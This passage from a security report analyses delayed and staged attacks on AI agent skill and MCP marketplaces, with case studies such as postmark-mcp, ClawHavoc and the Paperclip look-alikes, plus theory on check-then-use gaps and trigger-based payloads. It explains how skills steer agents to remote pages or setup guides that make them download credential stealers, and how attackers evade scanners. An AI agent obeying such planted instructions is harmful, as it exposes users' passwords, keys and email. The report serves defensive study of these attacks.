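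Marketplaces can also review every update to skills and plugins, provided that they check changed instructions as well as changed code. The Cyberhaven incident shows that such reviews can miss malicious updates. Remote MCP servers are harder to review because their operators can change them without submitting an update.

### Banning remote code

Chrome's current extension format, Manifest V3, forbids remotely hosted code. Google's *Deal with remote hosted code violations* defines this as anything the browser executes from outside the extension's own files. A publisher who wants to change the code must therefore submit a new version, which gives reviewers a chance to inspect it. This rule is very useful against delayed attacks because without it, an attacker can pass review with an extension that contains no malicious code and supply the payload later.

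The ban on remotely hosted code has limits even in browsers. It depends on enforcement, and Koi describes ShadyPanda's extensions downloading and running new code every hour. Google's definition of remotely hosted code also excludes data, such as settings files. The attacker who compromised Cyberhaven's extension put the code for stealing information in the package but kept the name of the target website on a server, so a reviewer could have read the code without learning which site it targeted.

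The gap is much wider for agents, because they can also follow instructions written in prose. The first section described a skill that sends the agent to a web page for the current house style. No browser executes that page, so a marketplace that copied Google's definition word for word would have no grounds for refusing the skill.

Google's *Improving security in Manifest V3* states the rule more broadly, requiring all of an extension's *logic* to be in the package. An agent marketplace could adopt this version and define logic to include any instructions the agent is supposed to follow. Reviewers could then reject a skill that tells the agent to follow instructions on a remote page, but accept one that tells it to summarise a remote page.

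The second skill isn't safe either. A browser can treat a file as data and never run it, but a model that opens a page to summarise it may still follow an instruction on that page. The broader rule is worth having because it would remove a convenient hiding place and make violations easier to recognise, but it would not create the technical separation between code and data that browsers have. Applied strictly, it would also exclude remote MCP servers, whose logic is remote by design, so a marketplace that wants to list them needs a separate rule.

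### Verifying publishers and protecting their accounts

Verifying publishers' identities would not have stopped the main attacks here. ShadyPanda's extensions had badges, Cyberhaven was a real company, and the tokens in the first GlassWorm attack belonged to real developers. An attacker who steals a verified account also gets its badge.

Verification is more useful against counterfeits. *Open VSX Unblocks Extension IDs Used in Malware Campaign* (Gooding, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Open VSX removed three names from its list of malicious extensions so that the publishers the attackers had impersonated could claim them. Reserving the names of well-known tools for their makers beforehand would have reduced the cleanup.

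Stores and publishers have responded to theft mainly by securing publishing accounts. The Eclipse Foundation shortened the default life of publishing tokens and gave them a recognisable prefix so that scanners can spot leaked ones. Cyberhaven removed its developers' permanent access to the store and arranged for its security team to be notified of every new release. It complained that the Chrome Web Store gave publishers few controls. In 2026, Google began letting publishers assign each member of an account one of four roles, which should make it easier to limit what each member can do.

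All of this applies to agent marketplaces too, because their publisher accounts work in much the same way. The easiest measure is probably to alert several people at the publisher about every new version. Cyberhaven's own staff discovered the attack on their extension, and an alert might have saved them most of those 22 hours if someone had been checking email on Christmas morning.

### Disabling copies that users already have

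Delisting an extension protects people who have not yet installed it. Koi warned that ShadyPanda's extensions remained in users' browsers after the stores removed them. Google's rules also allow it to disable extensions that violate its policies, not just delist them.

Cyberhaven repaired its extension by publishing a clean version, 24.10.5, which reached users through the same automatic updates that had spread the attack. This remedy depends on an honest publisher regaining control of the account. Sometimes the publisher is the attacker, as Koi believes ShadyPanda was, so a store also needs a way to disable an extension without the publisher's cooperation.

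Remote disabling works only partly for agents. A browser is a single program that can check a store's instructions and switch an extension off. But a user may have copied a skill's folder into several agents made by different companies, and the marketplace can disable only the copies in software that checks with it.

An operator with this power will sometimes use it on the wrong target, and mistakes can be slow to undo. MeetingTV was still on some security vendors' blocklists in June 2026, almost four months after Koi corrected its report. Anyone who publishes a list of extensions to disable should therefore be able to publish corrections just as quickly, and the software that reads the list should apply both.

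## Documented cases in agent marketplaces

Agent marketplaces are much younger than package registries and browser stores, so their record of delayed and staged attacks is short. Four attacks and one experiment, all between September 2025 and August 2026, left enough evidence to reconstruct. Security vendors reported all four attacks, ran the experiment, and supplied most of the figures. Outsiders can check many of the dates against public records, but very few of the victim counts.

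### postmark-mcp and its fifteen clean versions

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their own software. It offers an MCP server so that agents can send email too. In September 2025 the server's code was on GitHub, but Postmark had not published it on npm. Somebody else copied the code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. Postmark says it had no involvement with the package.

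- 15 September 2025: the publisher uploads version 1.0.0, according to Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025).
- 17 September: the publisher releases version 1.0.16, which sends them a blind copy of every email, according to The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025). Version 1.0.18 appears the same day.
- 25 September: Koi reports the attack. By then the package has gone from npm.
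- 26 September: OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious software, lists the package as malicious from 1.0.16.

According to Snyk's dates, the first version of postmark-mcp came only two days before the harmful one, and The Hacker News gives the same upload date. BeyondMachines' *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing data from AI powered email* instead says the publisher maintained a harmless server for several months, and Koi writes that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. The confusion probably comes from the version numbers. Koi counts fifteen clean versions, which sounds like a long history, but the publisher released them all in about two days. A marketplace that scores extensions by their track record should therefore measure that record in days rather than versions.

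The publisher already had some credibility. Koi describes the publisher as a software engineer with a real name and a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects, and The Hacker News reports 31 other npm packages from the same account. The package also used Postmark's name.

Koi estimates that 300 organisations were affected, assuming that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads are in active use, each by a separate organisation. If each organisation sends 10 to 50 emails a day, as Koi also assumes, 3,000 to 15,000 emails are stolen daily. Koi calls this a guess and offers no evidence for the active-use rate or the number of emails.

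The weakest step in Koi's estimate is from downloads to organisations. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, which fits Koi's weekly figure, since the package was on npm for ten days at most. But a person or automated system that fetched every version would count about 18 times. If every downloader had done this, there would have been about 90 of them, and Koi's 20% would leave 18 organisations. Both that assumption and Koi's, that nobody downloaded the package twice, are extreme. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* gives the starting figure as 15,000 users, which must be an error, because 20% of 15,000 is 3,000.

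The change was easy to see by comparing versions. Snyk found that the only notable difference between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 was a short change to the email code that added a fixed outside address as a hidden recipient. The agent had no way to notice this, because the tool did not offer it a blind-copy field and, after each email, returned only the visible recipient, the subject and a message number. A log of the agent's tool calls would therefore have looked normal, but the company's email logs would have shown the extra recipient.

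Koi says its software flagged version 1.0.16 as soon as the behaviour changed, but the public warning came eight days after the release. The publisher did not answer when Koi made contact and instead deleted the package from npm, which did not stop any installed copy from sending out emails.

### ClawHavoc and its replaceable pages

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that runs on the user's device and takes requests through ordinary chat apps. Its marketplace, ClawHub, distributes skills.

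- 27 January 2026: the first malicious skills appear, according to SkillSafe's *ClawHavoc*, a vendor's account that argues for checking skills before installation.
- 2 February: OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) is already adding newly found skills to its list.
- Early February: Koi (2026) audits all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and finds 341 malicious ones. It attributes 335 to a single campaign, which it calls ClawHavoc.
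- 3 February: ClawHub removes one malicious listing, but a variant with nearly 100 installations stays up, according to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*.
- 16 February: Koi raises its count to 824 malicious skills out of more than 10,700.
- 17 May: an account publishes two more skills that use the same lure, according to Unit 42.

Most of the skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube utilities and the like. Their documentation looked professional, but it told the user to install a helper program first. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus software cannot open. On a Mac, the instructions led to a page on a public text-sharing site, which contained code that downloaded a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. VirusTotal (2026), which checks files for malware, examined one of these skills and found nothing technically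 malicious in its file. It attributed the attack to the setup steps that the user was told to follow.

ClawHavoc belongs with the delayed attacks because its intermediate page let attackers update the payload without changing the published skill, according to Unit 42. However, Unit 42 does not document a specific swap, and most of these skills were harmful from their first day. A reviewer who followed the link in February could have found the payload. The page mainly gave attackers a way to replace the first payload if someone blocked it.

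Koi also found two skills outside the main campaign that did wait for a trigger. They searched Polymarket, a site for betting on future events, and most of their code worked. A hidden line contacted the attacker's server only when the user ran a search, so installing such a skill in a closed environment without using it would not have revealed the attack.

Koi's count more than doubled in about two weeks, but the marketplace grew faster. The share of malicious skills fell from 12% to less than 8%, and it was about 6% among the roughly 7,800 skills added in between. Other estimates from early 2026 differ widely. Snyk's researchers confirmed 76 malicious skills, or 1.9% of their sample, while Unit 42 cites a Bitdefender estimate of about 17%. Snyk's sample included a second marketplace, skills.sh, according to its *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*. The firms also took their samples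 on different days, and the catalogue was changing quickly. *From Capability to Vulnerability* (2026), a study of 238,180 skills, found that examining a skill without the rest of its repository substantially overestimates the risk. Koi says that a human researcher validated all 341 of its original findings, which should have removed most false alarms. Still, an operator would be unwise to plan around any of these percentages.

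Nobody has published a credible count of victims. The number of malicious skills is a poor substitute, because 28 of the original 341 had names that were variations on "ClawHub" and many others had names that differed only by a few random letters at the end. Some may have had no users.

The May skills used the same fake prerequisite as February's but sent victims to a different server and installed a different theft program, so a blocklist of February's addresses and files would not have caught them. Unit 42's confirmation is not fully independent, because its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, lists Koi's software among its products. VirusTotal's examination is better corroboration.

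### money-radar and its changing advice

Unit 42 described a subtler kind of manipulation in the same review of ClawHub, which covered February to May 2026. A skill called money-radar offered advice on brokerages, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and money transfers to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Unit 42 does not say when the skill was published. OpenClaw deleted the skill and banned the account after Unit 42 reported it.

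Each time somebody used the skill, the agent first fetched a list of about 60 financial products from the publisher's website. Every product had a referral link that could earn the publisher a commission, and the skill told the agent always to use these links. The publisher could edit the list to change what agents using the skill recommended, though Unit 42 does not report how many installations there were. To users, the recommendations would look like the assistant's own advice.

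Unit 42 shows that the publisher had this control but gives no dated example of a change. The skill's instructions stated in Chinese that the links tracked referrals, so whether this was an attack depends partly on what users knew. Many comparison websites earn money in a similar way. The case for removal is stronger because Unit 42 had previously seen the same domain in campaigns that trick people into pasting harmful commands.

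money-radar also exposes a gap in Google's rule that all of an extension's logic must be in its package. The instruction to recommend the listed products was in the package, and the list itself was only data. A marketplace could accept the skill under that rule and still have no control over its advice. To refuse it, the operator would need a separate rule, for example that a skill giving financial advice must tell the user about commissions and must not take its recommendations from a list that the publisher can edit unseen.

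### AIR's landing-page experiment

In June 2026 the security firm AIR described an experiment in which it carried out the full page swap. It had published a skill called brand-landingpage, which it presented as a way to build web pages with Stitch, Google's design tool. The skill contained instructions for the agent to install Stitch software by following linked documentation. AIR controlled the linked site, which at first led to Google's real documentation.

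The skill was public by 23 April, when a scanner whose verdicts appear on skills.sh rated it safe, according to Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026). On 2 May, Gen Agent Trust Hub also passed a skill of the same name.

To find users, AIR then submitted the skill to a GitHub repository of 156 skills with around 36,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. The stars were for the whole repository, but a casual visitor could take them as endorsements of the skill. AIR also bought an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the linked page with one containing instructions for agents to download and run a script. The Hacker News reports that the script only emailed the user's address to AIR. This is much less harmful than stealing passwords, although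 the users presumably had not agreed to take part.

AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It counted them by the emails it received, so only AIR can check the number. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* and The Hacker News both note that the firm was launching its own managed marketplace for skills and that nobody has confirmed the figure. The experiment's conclusion would still hold if the count were much lower.

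News reports say the scanners failed because the linked page was outside the scan, but the April audit suggests that this is only part of the reason. Gen Agent Trust Hub noticed the link but described the site as the "vendor's domain" and the installation as standard procedure. The site did not belong to Google, which owns Stitch. Checking who owned the domain would have raised doubts in April, while the page was still harmless. Following the link then would not have helped, because the scanner would have found Google's real documentation.

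### The Paperclip look-alikes

The Paperclip campaign is the best-documented delayed attack on an agent marketplace so far. Paperclip is a popular AI tool that comes with a set of skills. In July 2026, an attacker published copies of these skills on skills.sh, a marketplace that lists skills from GitHub repositories and is run by the software company Vercel. This date comes from Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*.

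- 2 July: the attacker registers a domain and a GitHub organisation with names close to Paperclip's, and copies the project's entire source code.
- 5 July: skills.sh shows the first installs. The skills are unchanged copies of the originals.
- 6 July: the attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the repository. The skills remain clean.
- 11 July: the attacker adds a harmful setup guide in seven places. On the same day, the skills reach number 8 on the marketplace's list of trending skills.
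- 13 July: the attacker publishes a malicious package on PyPI that imitates another AI tool, Browser Use. Researchers spot it in under two hours.
- 20 July: the attacker publishes a second PyPI package, this time imitating Paperclip. Researchers spot it within an hour.
- 30 July: the attacker makes the copied Paperclip software run the malicious code automatically when somebody installs it.
- 1 August: Zenity finds the skills, which are still trending.
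- 2 August: Vercel and GitHub remove the listings and repositories, within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

The harmful instructions were in a secondary file, a setup guide, much like the file of board-meeting rules in Tidy Minutes. The agent opened the guide only when somebody wanted to install or start Paperclip. Its instructions were to download and run a program from the attacker's server, which collected passwords and access keys from over a hundred possible locations. The skills also referred to one another, so an agent could start with a harmless-looking file and reach the guide in two steps. One warning sign was that the guide described the attacker's copy, in plain English, as the only supported way to install Paperclip and steered agents away from the official package.

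Another sign appeared earlier, from 6 to 11 July, when the repository contained malicious code but its skills were still clean. A reviewer who opened only the skill folders would have missed it. *From Capability to Vulnerability* recommends reviewing the whole repository mainly to reduce false alarms, but in this case doing so could also have caught the attack before the skills became dangerous.

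By 2 August, the counters on skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole group. Zenity stresses that these are not unique users and that it does not know how many victims there were. On 11 July, the leading skill showed 7,800 installs, almost exactly a sixth of the 46,600 shown for six skills together. Three weeks later, individual skills showed nearly 300,000 each, again about a sixth of the total. The simplest explanation is that people usually installed the six skills as a set and the marketplace counted each set six times. That would reduce the 1.7 million to fewer than 300,000 installations, and some of those would be repeats by the same user or by automated systems. Only users whose agents then met one of the triggers would have lost anything.

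The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that Zenity sells agent security. Zenity announced the research at the same time as AI Total, a free service that tests skills by running them, so it had good reason to emphasise what such tests can find. The removals by Vercel and GitHub, and independent records of the PyPI packages, are strong evidence that the attack happened. Copied instructions may remain on users' machines and in other repositories.

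### How the five cases compare

| | postmark-mcp | ClawHavoc | money-radar | AIR's experiment | Paperclip look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean period | 2 days | None for most skills | None known | Unknown; public by 23 April 2026 | 6 days |
| What changed | A new version added a hidden recipient | Attackers could replace the payload behind a linked page | The publisher could edit the product list | AIR replaced a linked page | The attacker added a setup guide to the repository |
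| Trigger | Sending an email | Following the fake prerequisite | Using the skill | Following the setup link | Mainly a request to install or start Paperclip |
| Finder | Koi | Koi, with others reporting at about the same time | Unit 42 | AIR disclosed it | Zenity Labs |
| Dwell time | At most 8 days, from harmful release to removal | About 6 days, from first skills to first reports, if SkillSafe's date is right | Unknown | Unknown | 21 days to discovery, 22 to removal |
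| Reach | 1,643 downloads; Koi estimates 300 organisations | No total | Unknown | 26,000 agents | 1.7 million installs |
| Reliability of reach | Downloads are a count; organisations are a guess | Number of skills is no guide to victims | No figure to judge | AIR's own unconfirmed count | A marketplace count that greatly overstates users |

The clean periods are much shorter than those of xz Utils or ShadyPanda, whose attackers waited years. One possible reason is that attackers gain little by waiting in a marketplace where a copied skill can reach the trending list within a week. Another is that these marketplaces are too new for anyone to have waited years. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in November 2024, so no MCP server could have been clean for more than ten months when postmark-mcp turned malicious. The table therefore cannot show that attackers on agent marketplaces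 are impatient, and it would omit an extension published in 2026 for an attack planned for 2028.

Longer dwell times have probably occurred. Zenity (2026) mentions another malicious skill that went undetected for several months, reached more than 250,000 installs and became one of the 150 most popular skills on its marketplace. If skills.sh is typical, the skill probably had far fewer users than installs.

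### Why PyPI's watchers were faster

In the Paperclip campaign, the same attacker used similar theft code and the same server on PyPI and skills.sh in the same month, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two. Researchers found the PyPI packages within two hours and the skills after 21 days.

The comparison covers only two packages and one group of skills, and PyPI is not always this fast. The Amazon credential stealer described earlier lasted about 44 months there. Zenity also reports that both PyPI projects recorded downloads until 26 July, 13 days after researchers spotted the first one, so some users may have been exposed for much longer than two hours. The difference is still large, and it probably has several causes.

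More people were watching PyPI than the skills marketplace. OSV's *MAL-2026-10484* (2026) combines reports on the first package from Amazon's security scanner and independent researcher Kamil Mańkowski, with timestamps nine minutes apart. Mańkowski also reported the second package. Zenity came across the skills while running a large batch through its detonation system for a conference talk. Without the talk, the skills might have stayed up longer.

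The PyPI packages were also easier to recognise because they contained the theft code themselves. According to OSV, that code searched for a long list of well-known password and key files and sent them to a fixed address, which few legitimate browser tools do. The skills instead contained setup instructions that fetched the theft code from elsewhere. This difference can explain only part of the delay, because a command to download and run an unknown program is also a familiar warning sign, and ClawHavoc had made it notorious five months earlier. But many legitimate installation guides contain similar commands, so a scanner that flags them all will produce many false alarms.

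postmark-mcp helps to separate these two explanations. It was on npm, an established registry that many security companies monitor, and its harmful code was in the package. The public warning still took eight days. Adding a hidden recipient looks like ordinary email code, whereas collecting every password on a computer does not. A well-watched registry therefore seems to help most when the payload looks like known malware.

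The attacks also differed in timing. OSV lists only one version of the first PyPI package, which was malicious from the start, so watchers needed only to check the new upload. The Paperclip skills were clean when skills.sh first listed them and became malicious later, through an edit to the GitHub repository that left their names and listings unchanged. An audit on skills.sh covers a skill only as it was when audited. For example, Socket's *paperclip* (2026) ties a 4 April warning about an unrelated Paperclip skill to one commit. Socket objected that the skill's installer did not match the official publisher, and the July look-alikes had the same problem. The check therefore existed three months before the attack, but it would have had to run again after 11 July.

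The trigger may have delayed the attack further. Importing the first PyPI package was enough to start the theft, but the Paperclip guide had an effect only when an agent needed to set up Paperclip. A tester who asked the skill to plan a project on a machine that already had Paperclip would probably never have opened the guide.

The most easily avoidable cause was that nobody connected the two discoveries. OSV's entry of 13 July listed the attacker's domain, and since 11 July the skills had contained instructions for agents to download a program from that domain. Searching every file on skills.sh for it would have found the skills 19 days before Zenity did. The second PyPI discovery was another chance to make the connection. Hacktron's *paperclip-ai @0.1.1* (2026), a copy of the public record, assigns that package to the same campaign as the first and has the name Paperclip in its title.

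An attacker can defeat this kind of search by using a different domain for each marketplace. This attacker used the same domain across marketplaces, even after researchers had exposed it, and ClawHavoc's attackers reused the same lure for months. An operator can search the whole catalogue, including secondary files, whenever OSV publishes a new malicious domain. This takes little effort and does not require the operator to recognise the attack independently.

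## Why an evaluation of a single step misses these attacks

When a scanner rated AIR's landing-page skill safe in April 2026, the package contained nothing harmful. AIR then replaced the page the skill linked to, which made the rating wrong even though the skill itself had not changed.

A single-step evaluation describes one extension on one day under one set of conditions. An operator who relies on it for months, across thousands of users, makes five assumptions. Each has failed in a known case:

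1. The package will not change. postmark-mcp was clean for fifteen versions and copied every email to its publisher from the sixteenth.
2. Everything relevant is inside the package. ClawHavoc's skills sent Mac users to an outside page for the harmful code.
3. The test resembles real use. Two skills on ClawHub contacted an attacker only when somebody used them to search Polymarket.
4. The extension acts alone. event-stream had no payload of its own, and the payload in flatmap-stream did nothing outside Copay.
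5. Nothing carries over from earlier sessions. ShadyPanda's harmful updates could presumably use permissions that people had granted years before.

Computer scientists worked out most of the theory behind these failures decades before anyone published a skill.

### The gap between checking and using

*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes a flaw called "time of check to time of use", in which a program checks that an object has some property, then acts as if the object still has it after it has changed. In one example, an old Unix mail program checked that a user's mailbox was an ordinary file before adding a letter to it. The check was correct when it ran, but an attacker who swapped the file just afterward could make the program write the letter into the system's password file.

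An attacker can exploit such a flaw only if time passes between the check and the use, and the attacker can change something during that interval. In the mail program the interval was brief, so the attacker had to win a race. A marketplace attacker does not need to act quickly. The Paperclip look-alikes were on skills.sh for six days before the harmful setup guide appeared, and the attacker could have waited six months.

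Bishop and Dilger also explain which references are dangerous. Unix programs can refer to a file by its path name, which the system looks up each time, or by a file descriptor, which stays attached to the file itself. Another program can redirect a path name between two uses but cannot redirect a descriptor. Extensions contain many references that behave like path names, including web links, remote server addresses, repository branches, and package names with no fixed version. A cryptographic hash behaves more like a descriptor because it matches only one exact set of contents. Pinning therefore protects a package but not the pages it links to.

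Such links are common. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that AIR scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822 (12.5%) pointed to at least one outside source of instructions that might change. Snyk's researchers flagged far fewer on ClawHub, 2.9%, probably because the two firms used different criteria, though AIR also sells a marketplace and may benefit from a higher figure. Most such links presumably lead to ordinary documentation, and a scanner can't easily pick out the harmful ones. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* explains that scanners work by matching patterns, and AIR's skill contained none that they could match.

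Bishop and Dilger built a tool that searched a program for risky intervals and left a person to judge whether an attacker could exploit each one on a particular system. A marketplace could divide the work similarly, with software listing everything an extension will look up later and a reviewer checking who can change each item. For Tidy Minutes, the list would contain the name-lookup server and, if nobody had pinned the plugin, the repository branch. The developer controls both. For AIR's skill, the list would have had one suspicious entry, a "Google" page on a domain that Google did not own.

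Another remedy is to check again just before use. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies ten open-source agents that operate web browsers, where a page can change between the moment the agent reads it and the moment it clicks. A second check immediately before each action blocked every manipulation in the tests and added negligible delay, although a very short interval remains between the check and the action. The second check must cover whatever could have changed. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) calls this family of flaws "checked once, trusted forever" and gives the example of a package signature that a system verifies at installation and then relies on at every later use. Verifying that signature daily would expose tampering with the package but would not have exposed AIR's page swap, because the package stayed the same.

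### Testing shows only the behaviour it provokes

Detonating an extension shows what it actually does, which reading it may not, but only for that test. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007), in *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis*, point out that the resulting report covers one run, in one environment, at one moment. They mention the Michelangelo virus, which delivered its payload only on 6 March, so a test on any other day would have missed it.

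Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues (2008) call this trigger-based behaviour in *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*. Their main example is a program that launches an attack only at 10:06 on 9 November. That is one minute of the 525,600 in a year, so trying times at random is, in their words, "hopelessly inefficient".

Most triggers are easier to meet than that. Suppose each test run has a 2% chance of meeting the trigger, independently of the others. All fifty runs in a test would miss it with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the test would have about a 64% chance of revealing the payload. A 95% chance takes 149 runs, and a 99% chance takes 228. Users are much more likely than testers to trigger the payload because together they run the extension far more often. If 10,000 people each use it once under the same conditions, about 200 of them will meet the trigger.

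The arithmetic depends heavily on the runs being independent. Fifty runs on one machine in one afternoon share the same date, language setting, accounts and installed software. If the trigger depends on any of these, the fifty runs test it no better than a single run would.

Some triggers cannot occur during a test. The NuGet database packages would stay dormant on any machine whose clock showed 2026, and the xz backdoor required a key that only the attacker had. More runs don't help in these cases, because the trigger has no chance of occurring in any of them. Suppose half of all dormant extensions have a trigger with a 2% chance of occurring in each run, and the other half have one that the test environment cannot produce. Fifty runs would find about 32% of the extensions, and no number of runs would find more than half. A tester couldn't tell from a clean result which half an extension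 belonged to.

Moser and colleagues built a system that explores what a program would do if its checks gave different results. When the program checks whether a file exists, for example, the system saves a snapshot at the point where the result affects what the program does next. It lets the program finish, then returns to the snapshot, changes the result, and observes the other branch. They also considered running each program under many combinations of operating system, installed software and date, but found this inefficient because most changes make no difference to most programs. Varying the environment this way also fails almost completely when the code is waiting for a command or an unusual file.

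MineSweeper, the tool that Brumley and colleagues built, treats the date or another input as an unknown. It collects the conditions that lead to each branch of the program, uses a solver to find a value that satisfies them, and runs the program with that value. In nine minutes it found that one version of the NetSky worm attacked between 6 and 9 a.m. on 26 February 2004. It took 28 minutes to find three significant dates in the MyDoom worm. The evaluation covered only four programs, and other people had already documented the triggers in the two worms, so it doesn't show how often the method finds unknown triggers. It does suggest that automatic analysis can find a date such as 8 August 2027 in a package's code. A condition that depends on a secret is much harder because the solver may be unable to work backwards to the secret. For example, event-stream's attacker encrypted the payload with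 a phrase from the target application.

No tool can find every trigger in every program. Brumley and colleagues derive this limit from the halting problem, which asks for a program that can determine whether any given program will ever finish. Such a program has been proven impossible. An extension could run a long calculation and do harm only when the calculation ends. A tool that could always predict the harm could also always predict whether a calculation ends, which is impossible.

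The proof rules out a detector that is right about every program, but a marketplace doesn't need one. It can refuse any extension whose code it cannot analyse. Some honest developers will have their extensions refused, but most of them can resubmit with more readable code.

Skills add a problem that these older tools don't address. MineSweeper looks for conditions in code, but the condition in Tidy Minutes' file of board-meeting rules is an English sentence. A language model decides whether it applies, so there is no formula for a solver to work on. A reviewer who reads the sentence may still spot it, so careful reading of a skill can catch an attack that extensive testing misses.

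The result of an evaluation also depends on which model runs the skill. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, gave three Claude models the same direct request to download and run a program, with the same pairs of skills loaded. Haiku 4.5 issued the commands to do both in all nine trials. Sonnet 4.6 refused all nine times. Opus 4.7 refused once and issued only the download command in the other eight trials. Anthropic has since released newer models, but the differences among these three show that a marketplace that tests a skill with a cautious model learns little about the risk to users who run a more compliant one.

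### Safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Security researchers in the 1980s wanted to build large secure systems out of small ones. They hoped to rely on properties such as noninterference, which means that the actions of users with access to secrets don't affect what other users can see. McCullough (1988) showed in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* that connecting systems that each have this property can produce a system that lacks it.

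UC Davis' *Lecture 12, April 24* (2026) gives an example of three characters who are each secure alone. Hughie can read a secret bit, a 0 or a 1, but cannot publish anything. Louie and Dewey can write on a public board but cannot read anything secret.

Louie and Dewey now each have a mailbox that Hughie can empty. A mailbox holds one message, and anyone who tries to add a second must wait. Louie's routine is to post two messages in his mailbox and then write 0 on the board. Dewey does the same with his own mailbox, but writes 1. Both get stuck after their first message. Hughie reads the secret bit and takes the message from Louie's mailbox if it is 0, or from Dewey's if it is 1. The owner of that mailbox can then post his second message and write on the board, which now shows the secret bit even though Hughie never wrote on it.

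Agents rarely need anything this clever, because the agent itself can carry data from one extension to another.

The theory does allow for safe combinations. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, describes a stricter property, restrictiveness, that survives when systems that have it are connected. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found that properties of this kind generally survive when systems run side by side or when one passes its output to the next, but not when each system's output can affect the other's input. An agent runs mostly on this kind of feedback, since the result of each tool call enters the context and influences the next call. McLean's proofs concern formally specified systems, so they apply to agents only by analogy, but the analogy is discouraging. More recently, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow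 Security for Interactive Systems*, show that a condition enforced by several practical programming tools can also fail when two programs run in parallel.

The form of a marketplace's rule determines whether it still works when a user installs several skills. A rule that no skill may both read private files and send data fails once a user installs one skill that reads and another that sends. A ban on any skill sending data works for any number of skills, as long as the agent has no other way to send. But Wang, Qian and colleagues detected outbound network access in 70.5% of the skills they examined, so that ban would exclude most of them.

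Wang, Qian and colleagues also tried to measure how often skills that are safe alone become dangerous together. They labelled 1,520 ClawHub skills with abilities such as reading files, sending data and starting programs, and listed ten combinations of abilities that they considered dangerous. More than half of the skills had at least one of these combinations on their own. The remaining 651 formed 211,575 pairs, and 22.25% of the pairs had at least one when the two skills' abilities were pooled.

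That figure is an upper bound because the labels came from simple text matching, which often counted a mention of an ability as the ability itself. When a person audited 200 of the flagged combinations, the weighted share that posed a real risk was 18.2%, with a plausible range of 11% to 27%. If that share also holds for pairs, about 4% of all pairs pose a real risk.

In a control experiment, the researchers asked six other models to download and run a program while varying which skills were installed. The models complied in 11 of 18 trials with a supposedly dangerous pair of skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 17 of 18 with no skills. So the first pair did not make the models more willing to comply. It determined what they could do, but whether they did it depended on the request and the model.

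Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, provide stronger evidence that combining skills can by itself cause harm. They paired skills that find things with skills that act on them in a mock environment, and counted a success only when the environment changed for the worse. The success rate was near zero when the agent had one skill and 33.6% when it had both. However, the researchers designed the cases to contain this danger, so the 33.6% rate doesn't measure how many pairs in a real marketplace are dangerous.

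Testing every pair of skills in advance is impractical. A registry of 10,700 skills, about the size of ClawHub in mid-February 2026, has about 57 million pairs. At one second per pair, a single machine would need about 660 days to test them. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub had more than 30,000 skills by March. That makes at least 450 million pairs, nearly eight times as many as in February, so the machine would have fallen further behind while it worked. The February registry also had about 204 billion groups of three.

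Comparing labels is far quicker than running tests, but it produces too many warnings. If the 10,700 skills resembled the sample from Wang, Qian and colleagues, about 4,600 would pass individually, and their pairs would generate about 2.3 million warnings, roughly four-fifths of them false. A user with 20 skills has only 190 pairs, which is why *Scan Before You Install* (2026) proposes examining a new skill together with a given set of other skills. A marketplace usually doesn't know what else its users have installed, so it can't run that check for them when a skill is submitted.

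### What one session leaves for the next

None of the marketplace attacks in the previous section depended on an agent's memory. The concern about memory comes from how agents work and from experiments.

The attacker in *Scan Before You Install* controls only material that the agent handles during legitimate work, such as a web page or a file from a repository, and cannot alter any installed skill. If a skill saves some of that text and the agent later reads it as instructions, the agent's behaviour can change in a session unrelated to the original material. The skill that saved the text may be benign, in which case a reviewer would correctly find nothing malicious in it.

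Good testing practice makes this kind of attack harder to see. Wang, Qian and colleagues started every trial in a fresh, empty folder, and in their most careful runs they confirmed that no memory or other skills had loaded. These precautions keep one trial from affecting another, but they also remove the notes, approvals and files that could carry a delayed attack forward.

A tester who keeps the memory between runs still has to meet two conditions by chance. Suppose a payload needs a note written in one session and a particular request in a later one, and a two-session test has an independent 2% chance of including each. The chance of both is 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500. Fifty such tests would have about a 2% chance of finding the payload, compared with 64% if it needed only one condition.

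An earlier skill can influence an agent's later decisions without leaving an instruction. Xie and colleagues tested whether agents would treat advice as permission. When an earlier skill had supplied findings or an audit-like comment, the agent's rate of risky approvals rose from 15.7% to 27.0%, although nobody had authorised anything. In another test, one skill's favourable security report led agents to go ahead with a harmful step more than 96.5% of the time on four of the five models. These experiments took place within a single task, so they did not test whether the same report, saved as a note, would still influence an agent a week later, though that seems likely.

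### Many malicious skills do not hide

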